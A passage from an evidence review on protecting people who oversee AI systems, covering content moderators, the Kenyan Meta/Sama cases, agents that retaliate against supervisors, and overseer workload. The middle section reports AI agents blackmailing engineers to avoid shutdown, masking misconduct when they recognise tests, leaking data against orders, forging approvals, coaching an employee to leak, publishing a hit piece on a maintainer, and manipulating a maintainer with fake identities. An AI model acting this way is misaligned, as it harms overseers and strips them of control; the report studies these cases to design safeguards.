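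These results do not rule out every version of the idea. Only about 6% of participants had moderation experience, the images were milder than those in real moderation queues, and participants could not adjust the blur. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who controlled the blur with a slider reported a better mood than people who saw unaltered images. In another study, working moderators spent two weeks with normal images and then two weeks with altered ones. Greyscale improved their positive mood, blurring worsened it, and neither changed their negative mood. Employers can reasonably offer adjustable controls but should not treat them as a reason to assign more disturbing material.

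### Limiting the exposure

If people have to see the material, an employer can cap their hours of exposure, rotate them onto other work and let them refuse particular tasks. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less than monthly scored hardly any lower than the weekly and monthly group. Whole days away from the material might therefore help more than slightly shorter daily sessions. The survey cannot establish this, because participants reported how often they saw content that they found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more of it distressing.

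Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and the number of hours a day that moderators spent on disturbing content. Most of the moderators spent about four hours or less, perhaps because their employers already capped exposure, so the study provides little evidence about people who spend eight. Both research groups recommend managing exposure, but neither tested a cap or a rotation scheme. Spence and DeMarco say that rotation and compulsory breaks have reduced distress in other jobs with high exposure.

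Even less evidence supports a right to refuse, though the case for it is simple. A tester who was abused as a child should not have to write in the voice of an abuser. The right means little if refusing lowers a person's pay or counts against their quota, or if they have to explain their history to a manager. A supervisor can avoid these problems by describing each task beforehand and offering an alternative that pays the same. Rotation and refusal both need enough trained staff to take over the work, which is also a problem for people who supervise AI agents.

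### Helping people recover

Many employers offer counselling. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress and wellbeing were no better. People who feel worse are more likely to seek help, which could hide a benefit. About 31% of the moderators had at least some concern that the service was not confidential, and they fared worse than the others on all three measures. An independent provider that gives the employer no information about individuals would remove one good reason for that concern.

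TaskUs, which supplies moderators to other firms, runs a more intensive programme during paid working time. Its sessions use role play, games and discussion to teach people to manage stress. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 of the company's moderators. Secondary traumatic stress stayed level during their first 11 to 16 months in the job, while burnout rose by about one point on a scale from 10 to 50.

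All the researchers worked for TaskUs. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have done without the programme, and TaskUs had screened applicants for resilience before hiring them. Savio and colleagues argue that withholding the programme from a control group would be unethical. An employer could avoid this problem by giving everyone the programme but starting some teams a few months later, or by comparing two versions, as Savio and colleagues suggest.

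Support that sounds pleasant can also fail to help. Savio and colleagues describe an experiment in which moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks. Those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress afterwards.

Talking to colleagues looks more promising. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey in which moderators who did so were less distressed, although that is a correlation too. Confidentiality agreements can get in the way because they usually cover the weaknesses that red-teamers find in a model. Pendse and colleagues think the agreements may not cover how the work made someone feel, and suggest that testers from different companies could meet to discuss their feelings. Few people will risk their job on that uncertainty, so the employer should state in writing that staff can discuss their health and the general nature of their work with a counsellor,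 a doctor or a peer group. Debriefing after a role-play session is standard advice for actors, but Pendse and colleagues cite no trial of it with red-teamers.

People may also need help after they leave. Spence and DeMarco note that symptoms of secondary trauma may not appear immediately, and many moderators stay in the job for less than two years. Former staff are largely missing from the research. Savio and colleagues had answers from only 131 of their 311 moderators at the last stage and could not tell how many of the others had left the company. If the worst affected resigned, the results would overstate how healthy moderators are on average. No trial in these papers tests aftercare, so employers have no trial evidence to help them decide how long to keep paying for counselling. A check some months after the last shift would at least find people whose symptoms started late.

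### The Kenyan cases and outsourcing

Some former Facebook moderators in Nairobi say they have had no aftercare since working for Sama, a contractor that moderated Facebook for Meta between 2019 and 2023. One told allAfrica, in *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (2026), that they were still receiving no mental health care and that most of them were getting worse.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, brought the first case in 2022. A group of about 185 followed in 2023, alleging poor pay, unfair dismissal and damage to their mental health. According to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026), they are seeking $1.6 billion and have described watching videos of child abuse and killings for hours without enough access to counsellors. Sama has said it offered unlimited mental health support and paid four times the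 local minimum wage. Meta says it requires contractors to provide on-site support from trained practitioners.

Much of the litigation so far has concerned whether Meta can be a defendant. Meta argued that it had no activities in Kenya and was not the moderators' employer. The Court of Appeal ruled against it in September 2024 (TRT World, *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*, 2024), but did not decide whether the work had made anyone ill. In 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination, which allAfrica's headline presents as a victory for the moderators. The case was before the court again on 19 October 2026 (Radio Generation, *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*, 2026). In August, 30 former moderators had also sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma,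 exploitation claims*, 2026). Spence and DeMarco note that a Spanish court has already ruled, in a different case, that a moderator's mental illness was due to work.

In August 2026, however, Kenya's parliament approved amendments to a business bill that make contractors such as Sama liable for workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) concludes that the changes in effect free Meta and other companies that outsource work to Kenya from legal responsibility. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) reports that in November the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

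The dispute matters for prevention because outsourcing divides control over the hazard. The client usually decides what goes into the queue, how accurate the decisions must be and which tools reviewers can use. The contractor hires the staff and arranges counselling. A contractor that halves its reviewers' daily exposure may break its agreement with the client, and a client that bears no liability has little reason to change the agreement. Support can also end when the client leaves. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people after Meta ended a major contract for other work.

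This arrangement is common. Only 19% of the international moderators in the survey by Gauthier and colleagues said that a major technology company employed them directly, and most earned $30,000 a year or less. Whatever the law requires, a client can put a daily exposure limit in the contract, pay for the extra staff needed for rotation, and set aside money for aftercare that continues if the contractor loses the work.

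## AI systems that threaten or retaliate against their supervisors

Threats and retaliation by an AI agent target a particular person, unlike disturbing material, which can harm a reviewer without being directed at them. The agent needs only information about its target and a way to send or publish that information.

### Blackmail in simulations

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment, in which an agent pursues its own aims against its users' wishes. Models from several developers faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude why*, from Anthropic, puts the highest blackmail rate at 96%, for Claude Opus 4. The threats included exposing extramarital affairs, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. Other scenarios tested whether the models would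 leak confidential information or let someone die.

The 96% rate is for one model in a scenario designed to provoke misconduct, and Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. Even so, the result shows that the safety training of the time could fail badly once a model had tools and a reason to misbehave. Anthropic says this happened because it had trained Claude 4 to behave well mostly in ordinary chat, without tools. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that a model that is polite in conversation will behave as well when it controls an email account.

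Anthropic then tried several ways of training the behaviour out. Training on examples that closely resembled the tests, but in which the assistant passed up the chance to do harm, reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well even though they were quite unlike the tests.

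### How newer models behave

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed the original test without blackmailing anyone. This is progress, but a model can learn to behave well in a familiar scenario without becoming safer elsewhere. After training on similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5 and later models did.

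A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated. The model's blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Altering a model's internals may have other effects, so the 7% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail people in real offices. But the original 0% rate probably made Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was.

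Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures in models from six developers by running them in simulated workplaces they had written and reading the transcripts. Some of the behaviour they found could seriously harm the person in charge, although their main cases do not involve blackmail to prevent a shutdown.

In one scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a startup founder who was keeping investors from learning about a payment to himself. In some runs the model helped him. In another, it sent facts from his files to a lawyer and, after he told it to stop, warned the investors while he was away. The founder was committing fraud in this scenario, but a model that misread an innocent person's accounts could do the same, and nobody could take the messages back. Lynch and colleagues think the model should have refused to help any further.

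Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a cybersecurity agent, made unauthorised changes and forged the approval of the employee who had given it instructions. Someone in her position could be blamed for changes she never approved.

An agent can also put a person at risk by enlisting them. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and came to believe that the company was publishing a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its attempt to email outsiders. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher played by another AI model, who could still post in an outside channel. Jenny said she might lose her job and be sued. The assistant acknowledged the danger and told her it would not ask her to sacrifice her career, but it gave her the evidence, kept her updated and drafted the message she eventually posted.

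Lynch and colleagues could not reliably measure how often models coach people in this way. They did find that models themselves sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs of that scenario, spread over 7 of the 13 models. Each model had only 20 runs. A model that leaked information 14% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of leaking nothing in 20 runs, so the absence of leaks is weak evidence of safety. Comparisons between models are also unreliable, because the researchers had refined each scenario against particular models.

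### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small improvement to matplotlib's speed. Shambaugh closed the request because the project required a person to take part in any new contribution, and because he had written up this task, labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), to help beginners learn. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having anyway.

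The account belonged to an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work across the internet. The agent researched Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In the post, it accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy and of rejecting the code out of ego and fear of competition. It then linked to the post in the discussion of its rejected code. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the incident to 11 February. The agent later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

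The agent's owner came forward anonymously about a week later. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the owner described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had instructions to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. When it told the owner about comments from maintainers, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. After the agent reported negative feedback, the owner told it to act more professionally. The owner left it running for six days after the attack.

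The owner also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back and not let people or other AIs intimidate it. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and one rule, in cruder words, was not to be unpleasant or leak private information. The agent could edit the file, and the owner did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

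Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the owner directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was only pretending to be an AI. He found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which supports the first explanation. This is good evidence that software did the work, but the owner could still have sent a short message telling it to retaliate.

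The harm was mainly to Shambaugh's reputation and time. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article that attributed quotations invented by an AI tool to Shambaugh, and later retracted it. Shambaugh's account mentions no lost job or lasting illness, and Shambaugh thinks replying quickly worked, at least for the time being. Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared, having already recognised the author as an AI agent and removed personal details from the databases of companies that sell them. A maintainer who thought that an obsessive stranger had written the post might have feared for their physical safety.

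The agent's owner was responsible for supervising it but barely did so. Nobody had assigned Shambaugh, a matplotlib volunteer, to that role. But like many overseers, he checked an agent's work and decided whether to accept it, and the attack followed directly from that decision.

### Other reported cases

A second case also involved software maintainers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in July in which agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Open-source maintainers*.

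In this case, an agent invented online identities and used them to pressure a real maintainer into approving malicious code. Scientific American reports that the maintainer rejected the code. The institute noticed the activity through general monitoring of its network and knew of no resulting harm. The permissive conditions make the case a poor guide to how ordinary office agents behave, but it shows that an agent given a technical task may try to manipulate a person who stands in its way, including someone who doesn't know that a test is under way.

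The closest real-world parallel to the blackmail experiments has much weaker evidence behind it. Barmak Meftah, a partner at the investment firm Ballistic Ventures, told a TechCrunch podcast about an employee who had tried to stop an agent from doing something. The agent allegedly searched the employee's mailbox, found compromising emails and threatened to send them to the board. Inc. Russia, which relayed the story, does not name the employee or the company, and reports that Meftah's firm has invested in Witness AI, which sells software for monitoring agents. The story may be true, but Meftah's account is second-hand, and he has a financial interest in concern about dangerous agents.

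*An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (Human Resources Director, November 2026) described an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry with an agent called Cass. Fry set up the situation, so it counts as a test rather than a workplace incident.

### Protecting the people an agent might target

An agent cannot threaten to reveal information it has never read, so employers should give it access only to what its task requires. An agent that sorts invoices, for example, needs the invoice mailbox but not its supervisor's inbox. Employers should block agents from personnel files, home addresses and any record of counselling, and should check shared drives, calendars and backups for copies. These restrictions also protect staff from one another. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail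 a fellow board member.

An AI system that is blocked from private files can still use public information against someone. The owner of the agent MJ Rathbun kept their own data away from it by running it on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts, but the agent used another person's public record to attack that person. An employer can reduce this risk by letting reviewers sign decisions with a team name and by paying to have reviewers' personal details removed from commercial databases.

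Restrictions on publishing and messaging would probably have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, if the agent did act alone. It could post to its blog and comment on other people's projects without anyone reading the text first. It would be safer to let the agent write drafts that only a person can send. If there are too many drafts to read properly, the employer can limit the agent to a fixed list of recipients and require approval for anything public or about a named individual. Someone other than the person a draft concerns should also see it, because a private threat depends on no one else knowing about it.

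These limits belong in the account's permissions because an agent can break a written rule. MJ Rathbun had a rule about decent behaviour and published the attack anyway. A second AI model can help screen outgoing messages but should not be the only check. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions, using transcripts in which that model had refused on ethical grounds. Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74% of the time when the right answer would supposedly help train such refusals away, and 3% of the time when the researchers reversed that consequence. A screening model might likewise pass a message because it is biased towards the agent that wrote it.

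Someone who receives a threat needs a person to tell and a way to reach them that the agent can't read. Blackmail works because the victim fears disclosure. An employer can weaken it by promising in advance that staff who report a threat won't be disciplined over an embarrassing secret the agent has found. The promise can't cover serious misconduct, but it would cover an affair or an unkind email about a manager. The person who takes the report should be able to have the agent stopped, preserve its messages and logs, and handle any public reply for the target. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record.

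The same route should be open to people in Jenny's position. If an agent asks an employee to send something the agent cannot send itself, the employee should be able to take the request to someone else before acting on it. The employee may still decide that the concern is justified and raise it, but should get advice from a person before deciding.

Finally, no one person should be the only obstacle to what an agent is trying to do. If two people can reject a change, or a written policy requires its rejection, pressuring one person achieves less. Colleagues can also take over the decision from someone who has been threatened. Small software projects may find this difficult because they may have only one or two active maintainers. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that such projects already worry about a flood of submissions from agents. They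 could ask maintainers of a related project to confirm contested rejections, or refuse submissions from any agent whose owner they cannot identify. Shambaugh wants the law to make owners traceable and liable, since a maintainer who is attacked may currently have nobody to complain to.

<!-- Note for the editor, not part of the text: S3 (Anthropic's 2025 "Agentic Misalignment" post) is deliberately unused. The researcher's note records that the paper was barred, with an order not to look for it elsewhere, and the post is the same study. The detailed set-up, rates by model, control conditions, lethal-variant results and effect of instructions are therefore missing; what is said of the study comes from S7, S8 and S9. If the bar does not cover the post, these can be added. No 2026 system card was among the pages either. -->

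## Setting a workload that an overseer can sustain

Few overseers will ever receive a threat from an AI agent, but any of them can be harmed by having too little or too much work. Someone who watches one reliable system for hours has too little to do and stops noticing things. Someone who supervises several busy agents may end the day exhausted, with much of the agents' work unread. The same person can experience both problems in a single shift.

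### Too little to do

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British aircrews missed German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In Mackworth's best-known test, people watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. Some sessions lasted more than two hours. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* describes how even highly motivated people could not stay attentive that long without making mistakes.

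Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it. Mackworth found a clear drop after the first half hour. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline.

Researchers still disagree about what changes in an overseer during a long watch. The overseer may become worse at telling a real problem from a normal event, may see the difference as well as before but want more evidence before reporting a problem, or may stop looking for a while because they are daydreaming or dozing. An overseer who has become reluctant to report doubtful cases may need feedback and an assurance that false alarms won't count against them, while one who has stopped looking needs a break.

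Monitoring is also not restful when little is happening. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes a group of theories in which sustained attention is itself stressful and demanding. An employer therefore shouldn't treat an afternoon of uneventful monitoring as recovery from a busy morning.

The size of the decline in these experiments may not carry over to people who supervise AI systems. Some of the classic results come from tasks with about 30 targets an hour, whereas someone supervising a good agent may wait days for a serious error. The overseer also has more interesting things to look at than a clock hand. But neither difference is much reason to expect overseers to stay alert for longer.

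### Too much to do

For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once. They typically began doing so to fill the time spent waiting for one agent to finish. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions. One participant, who sometimes ran five or six, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Participants failed to notice when agents had stalled or needed an answer, forgot which session was working on which feature, and struggled to resume their work after an interruption.

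Agents can reduce total work and still be tiring to supervise. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. The most demanding parts of supervision were reviewing code they had not written, tracking changes across files and sessions, and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete.

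Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to say that agents had made their job less satisfying and that other people's productivity made them doubt their own way of working. These correlations were moderate. The researchers recruited volunteers and discarded almost two-thirds of the submissions, mostly for suspiciously fast answers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

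*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) distinguishes the work of checking an AI system's output from the mental effort of reading, filtering and refining it. Some of the strain on overseers comes from having to choose between options, as when an agent offers five plausible designs and the overseer has to compare them. Asking the agent for one recommendation, with alternatives only on request, would spare the overseer some of that effort, but it would also make it easier to accept a poor recommendation.

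### The "brain fry" survey

In March 2026 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published the most widely reported figures on this kind of exhaustion. For *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, an article in Harvard Business Review, Julie Bedard and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. They defined brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Participants described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

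About 14% of the people who used AI said they had experienced brain fry. The figure was 18% in software engineering and 26% in marketing (ITPro, *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*). Workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose use required little. Among people with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of those without it (Rogelberg (2026), *'AI brain fry' is real*). People with brain fry also reported 33% more decision fatigue, 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones (UNLEASH, 2026).

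People who used AI to take over routine or repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower than people who did not. Burnout is a chronic state that includes emotional exhaustion and negative feelings about work, whereas brain fry is acute mental tiredness. Big Medium's *When Using AI Leads to Brain Fry* points out that handing over unpleasant tasks improved people's mood but still left them mentally tired. An employer that measures only burnout could therefore miss brain fry.

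A survey that questions people once cannot show that oversight caused their fatigue. People in overloaded jobs may both supervise more agents and feel more tired, and a tired person may find the same amount of oversight more demanding. The question, quoted in Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, was whether people had *ever* felt mental fatigue that results from excessive use or oversight of AI. Someone could answer yes after a single bad afternoon, and a yes also meant attributing the fatigue to AI.

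The 39% increase in major errors is self-reported. At most about 208 people can have reported brain fry, so even if the sample were random, the true difference in intentions to quit could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 16 points, compared with the nine measured. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* points out that BCG also sells advice on introducing AI.

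Studies that follow people over time give mixed results. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, of a US technology firm with 200 employees. AI tools increased people's workload, which led to more burnout. By contrast, *Beyond Productivity* (2026) cites a longitudinal questionnaire study by Vella and Blincoe in which professional developers generally thought that coding assistants helped with their cognitive load. Both results could be right, because an assistant that completes a line of code needs much less supervision than three agents working in parallel.

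The physiological evidence is weaker still. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites recordings of brain activity that showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were not overseeing an AI system, and reduced connectivity is not an injury. The survey gives an employer good reason to ask its own overseers about fatigue, but it can't be used to work out how many agents each of them can handle.

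### Estimating how many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a formula for that number, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the estimate as:

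agents per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The ratio is the number of other machines the person can attend to while the first runs alone, and the 1 stands for the first machine.

Suppose an AI agent runs alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. The formula gives 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. But the overseer also has to remember what each agent was doing and find out what has changed. If that takes 3 minutes, the interaction time is 8 minutes and the formula gives 20/8 + 1 = 3.5, or three whole agents. Olsen and Goodrich think recovering the context is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the machines are, and that recovering it takes more effort as the number of machines grows.

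To set an agent's neglect time, the employer has to decide how long an error can go unnoticed before it becomes unacceptable. The time until the agent asks a question is the wrong measure, because a coding agent can delete the wrong folder in its fourth minute and work until the twentieth without asking anything. If an error can go unnoticed for only a few seconds, as may be the case for an agent that can change customer records, no amount of attention is enough and the agent needs tighter permissions.

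When agents do different jobs, each one's neglect time has to be long enough for the overseer to deal with all the others. If an agent that answers customers can run alone for only 6 minutes, the overseer cannot also look after two agents that each need 5 minutes of attention, even if those two could run alone for an hour.

### Why the estimate is a ceiling

Crandall and colleagues describe fan-out as an upper bound. In the first example, five agents that each need 5 minutes take up all 25 minutes of every cycle, so the overseer has no time to take a break, think through a difficult decision or check something again.

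Agents also don't take turns. Suppose that the running time and the attention needed vary at random around averages of 20 and 8 minutes, and that agents wait in line when the overseer is busy. A standard queueing model, with exponentially distributed times, gives these results:

| Agents | Share of time the overseer is busy | Average wait before an agent gets attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 2 minutes |
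| 3 | 72% | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 85% | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 93% | 15 minutes |

Going from three agents to five triples the wait and leaves the overseer almost no spare time. Real agents may vary more or less than the model assumes, so an employer should measure both times from its own logs.

An overseer whose average workload is low can still get too many alerts at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person looking after ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. The formula also assumes that the machines are independent, which may not hold when they are exposed to a shared cause. The hailstorm over Beijing stopped many of Pony.ai's cars at once, and a faulty software update could do the same to a team of agents.

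Experiments support this caution. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), 12 people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. People lost any robot still inside after eight minutes. The number of objects they collected levelled off at six robots, but they lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. They also became worse at choosing which robot to help next.

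The formula did not consistently predict the best team size. People with only two robots kept interrupting them to adjust their routes, which shortened the measured neglect time and lowered the estimate. An employer that tests one overseer with one agent may similarly underestimate how many agents that person can oversee.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) used a simulation of unmanned aircraft to predict how many vehicles one person could supervise. Including waiting times cut the predicted number by up to 67%, mainly because of delays when the person had lost track of the situation. The number fell by 36% even when the person only had to handle exceptions.

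Making agents more independent may not solve the problem either. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents whose questions compete for one person's limited attention. Giving an agent more work it can do without further information can make it ask sooner, because it can continue that work while it waits for an answer. This can increase the demand on the person.

Researchers still use fan-out as a starting point. *FleetScape* (2026) used it to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for an experiment, after adding time for the pilot to regain awareness, and then observed how people coped at each size. An employer should also use fan-out to choose which workloads to test, and then see how people cope with them.

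### Turning the evidence into a schedule

Most of the evidence for the parts of a schedule comes from other kinds of work, so an employer should treat any schedule as a trial and adjust it.

**Number of agents.** In the example above, an overseer could start with two agents and add a third only if reviews remain careful and waiting does no harm. Three is also the usual number among the developers Long and colleagues interviewed, and self-reported productivity in the BCG survey peaked at three AI tools. These findings are weak support for choosing three, because a tool is not an agent and people judge their own productivity badly. In an experiment cited by Wu and colleagues, experienced developers believed AI had sped them up when they had taken 19% longer. There is also some experimental evidence that the number of agents affects strain. In *From One to Many* (2024), people found a task harder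 when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions.

**Batching.** An overseer needs time to recover the context on each return to an agent. If that takes 3 minutes, four separate questions require 12 minutes of recovery, while four asked together require about 3. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting all the changes for review, and the Berkeley researchers advise keeping AI work to a set part of the day. Neither recommendation comes from a trial of batching. A batch can also be too big. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes to several files. One small task per batch is a reasonable limit, but the agent should still interrupt for anything urgent or irreversible.

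**Breaks** have the best experimental support, at least for monotonous watching. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people watched a clock-like device while responding to flashes of light. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance on both tasks. Someone watching a live feed could therefore pause briefly every few minutes and hand over to someone else after half an hour, by which time Mackworth's participants had begun to miss more signals. The same decline is a reason to keep approval sessions short.

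When overseers are kept busy, the evidence mainly supports limiting session length. Paul's *Understanding Operator Fatigue, Frustration, and Cognitive Workload in Tactical Cybersecurity Operations* found that operators' fatigue, frustration and cognitive workload all rose significantly during an operation at the US National Security Agency. A break only works if the agents are paused or someone else is watching them. Checking a second agent while the first one runs doesn't count as a break, because it adds work.

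Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, but they did not test this. Moving someone from one approval queue to another probably gives them little rest, so the second task should require a different kind of attention. Rotation can also keep people in practice at the work itself.

**Shared shifts.** Two or more people can divide a long or high-stakes run so that no one has to stay until it ends. They should know enough about each other's agents to help. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) studied 28 people working with eight real robots and concluded that some overlap in responsibilities may be better than strict specialisation, because it gives flexibility and increases trust. Each agent still needs a named person responsible for it, or everyone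 may assume that someone else is watching. If handing over each agent takes 3 minutes, the first person needs to stay for 6 minutes to hand over two.

For two people who share four agents like the one in the example, a day might look like this:

- **9:00–9:30.** Both plan the tasks, set the agents' limits and agree which questions can wait.
- **9:30–11:00.** Each person supervises two agents. Halfway through, they pause their agents and leave their screens for ten minutes.
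- **11:00–13:30.** The agents stay paused. Both people have lunch and do work that involves no supervision.
- **13:30–15:00.** They supervise for a second period, with another break.
- **15:00–17:00.** They finish reviewing the day's batches and start no new runs.

The choice of 90-minute periods is a judgement, since none of the experiments above establishes the right length for this work. If the agents have to run all day, the employer needs a second pair of people, and someone on call for a fault that affects every agent at once.

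### Warning signs and incentives that defeat the limits

Mitchell and colleagues list several signs in a system's logs that an overseer is no longer checking properly. Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or they take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated. The overseer disagrees with the agent less often and stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. Agents wait for an answer without the overseer noticing. People may also notice symptoms themselves. A manager in the BCG survey described rereading the same material, second-guessing decisions and becoming impatient.

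None of these signs is conclusive, because reviews also get faster with practice and disagreement should fall if the agent improves. A manager who sees such a change should first ask the overseer about it and reduce the load for a few days. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure stops working once people have a reason to manipulate it. If managers judge people by the length of their reviews, some will leave a review open while they do something else. It is safer to use the data only to adjust workloads, not to evaluate performance.

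Limits in the schedule can fail if employees are rewarded for volume. Some companies treat high use of tokens, the units in which AI providers measure usage, as a sign of good performance. Meta counts lines of AI-generated code when assessing engineers, according to the Harvard Business Review extract in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026). Under such a system, an engineer loses credit for pausing an agent or rejecting bad code. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing these targets and rewarding good oversight instead. An employer could count time spent on careful reviews and rejected work as productive, and should leave breaks out of any calculation of output.

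Better tools can create the same pressure. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. In short coding tasks, the developers completed work at a 63% higher rate, supervised one more agent at peak, and spent less effort on tracking. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A manager who saw only the higher completion rate might raise everyone's quota, and the time saved would go to supervising a fourth or fifth agent instead of to better reviews.

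In the BCG survey, people whose managers gave them training and support with AI tools reported less brain fry, although their workplaces may also have differed in many other ways. Overseers need the authority to pause an agent or refuse an extra one without asking first. When they do either, the employer has to move the deadline or reassign the work, or they will soon stop using that authority.

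## Designing approval steps that catch errors

An overseer with a manageable workload can still approve something dangerous. Nearly all approval prompts concern harmless actions, so people learn that clicking is safe and gradually stop reading. Researchers call this complacency "approval fatigue." It can lead a company to believe that someone checks its agents' actions when nobody does.

### How often people notice a dangerous command

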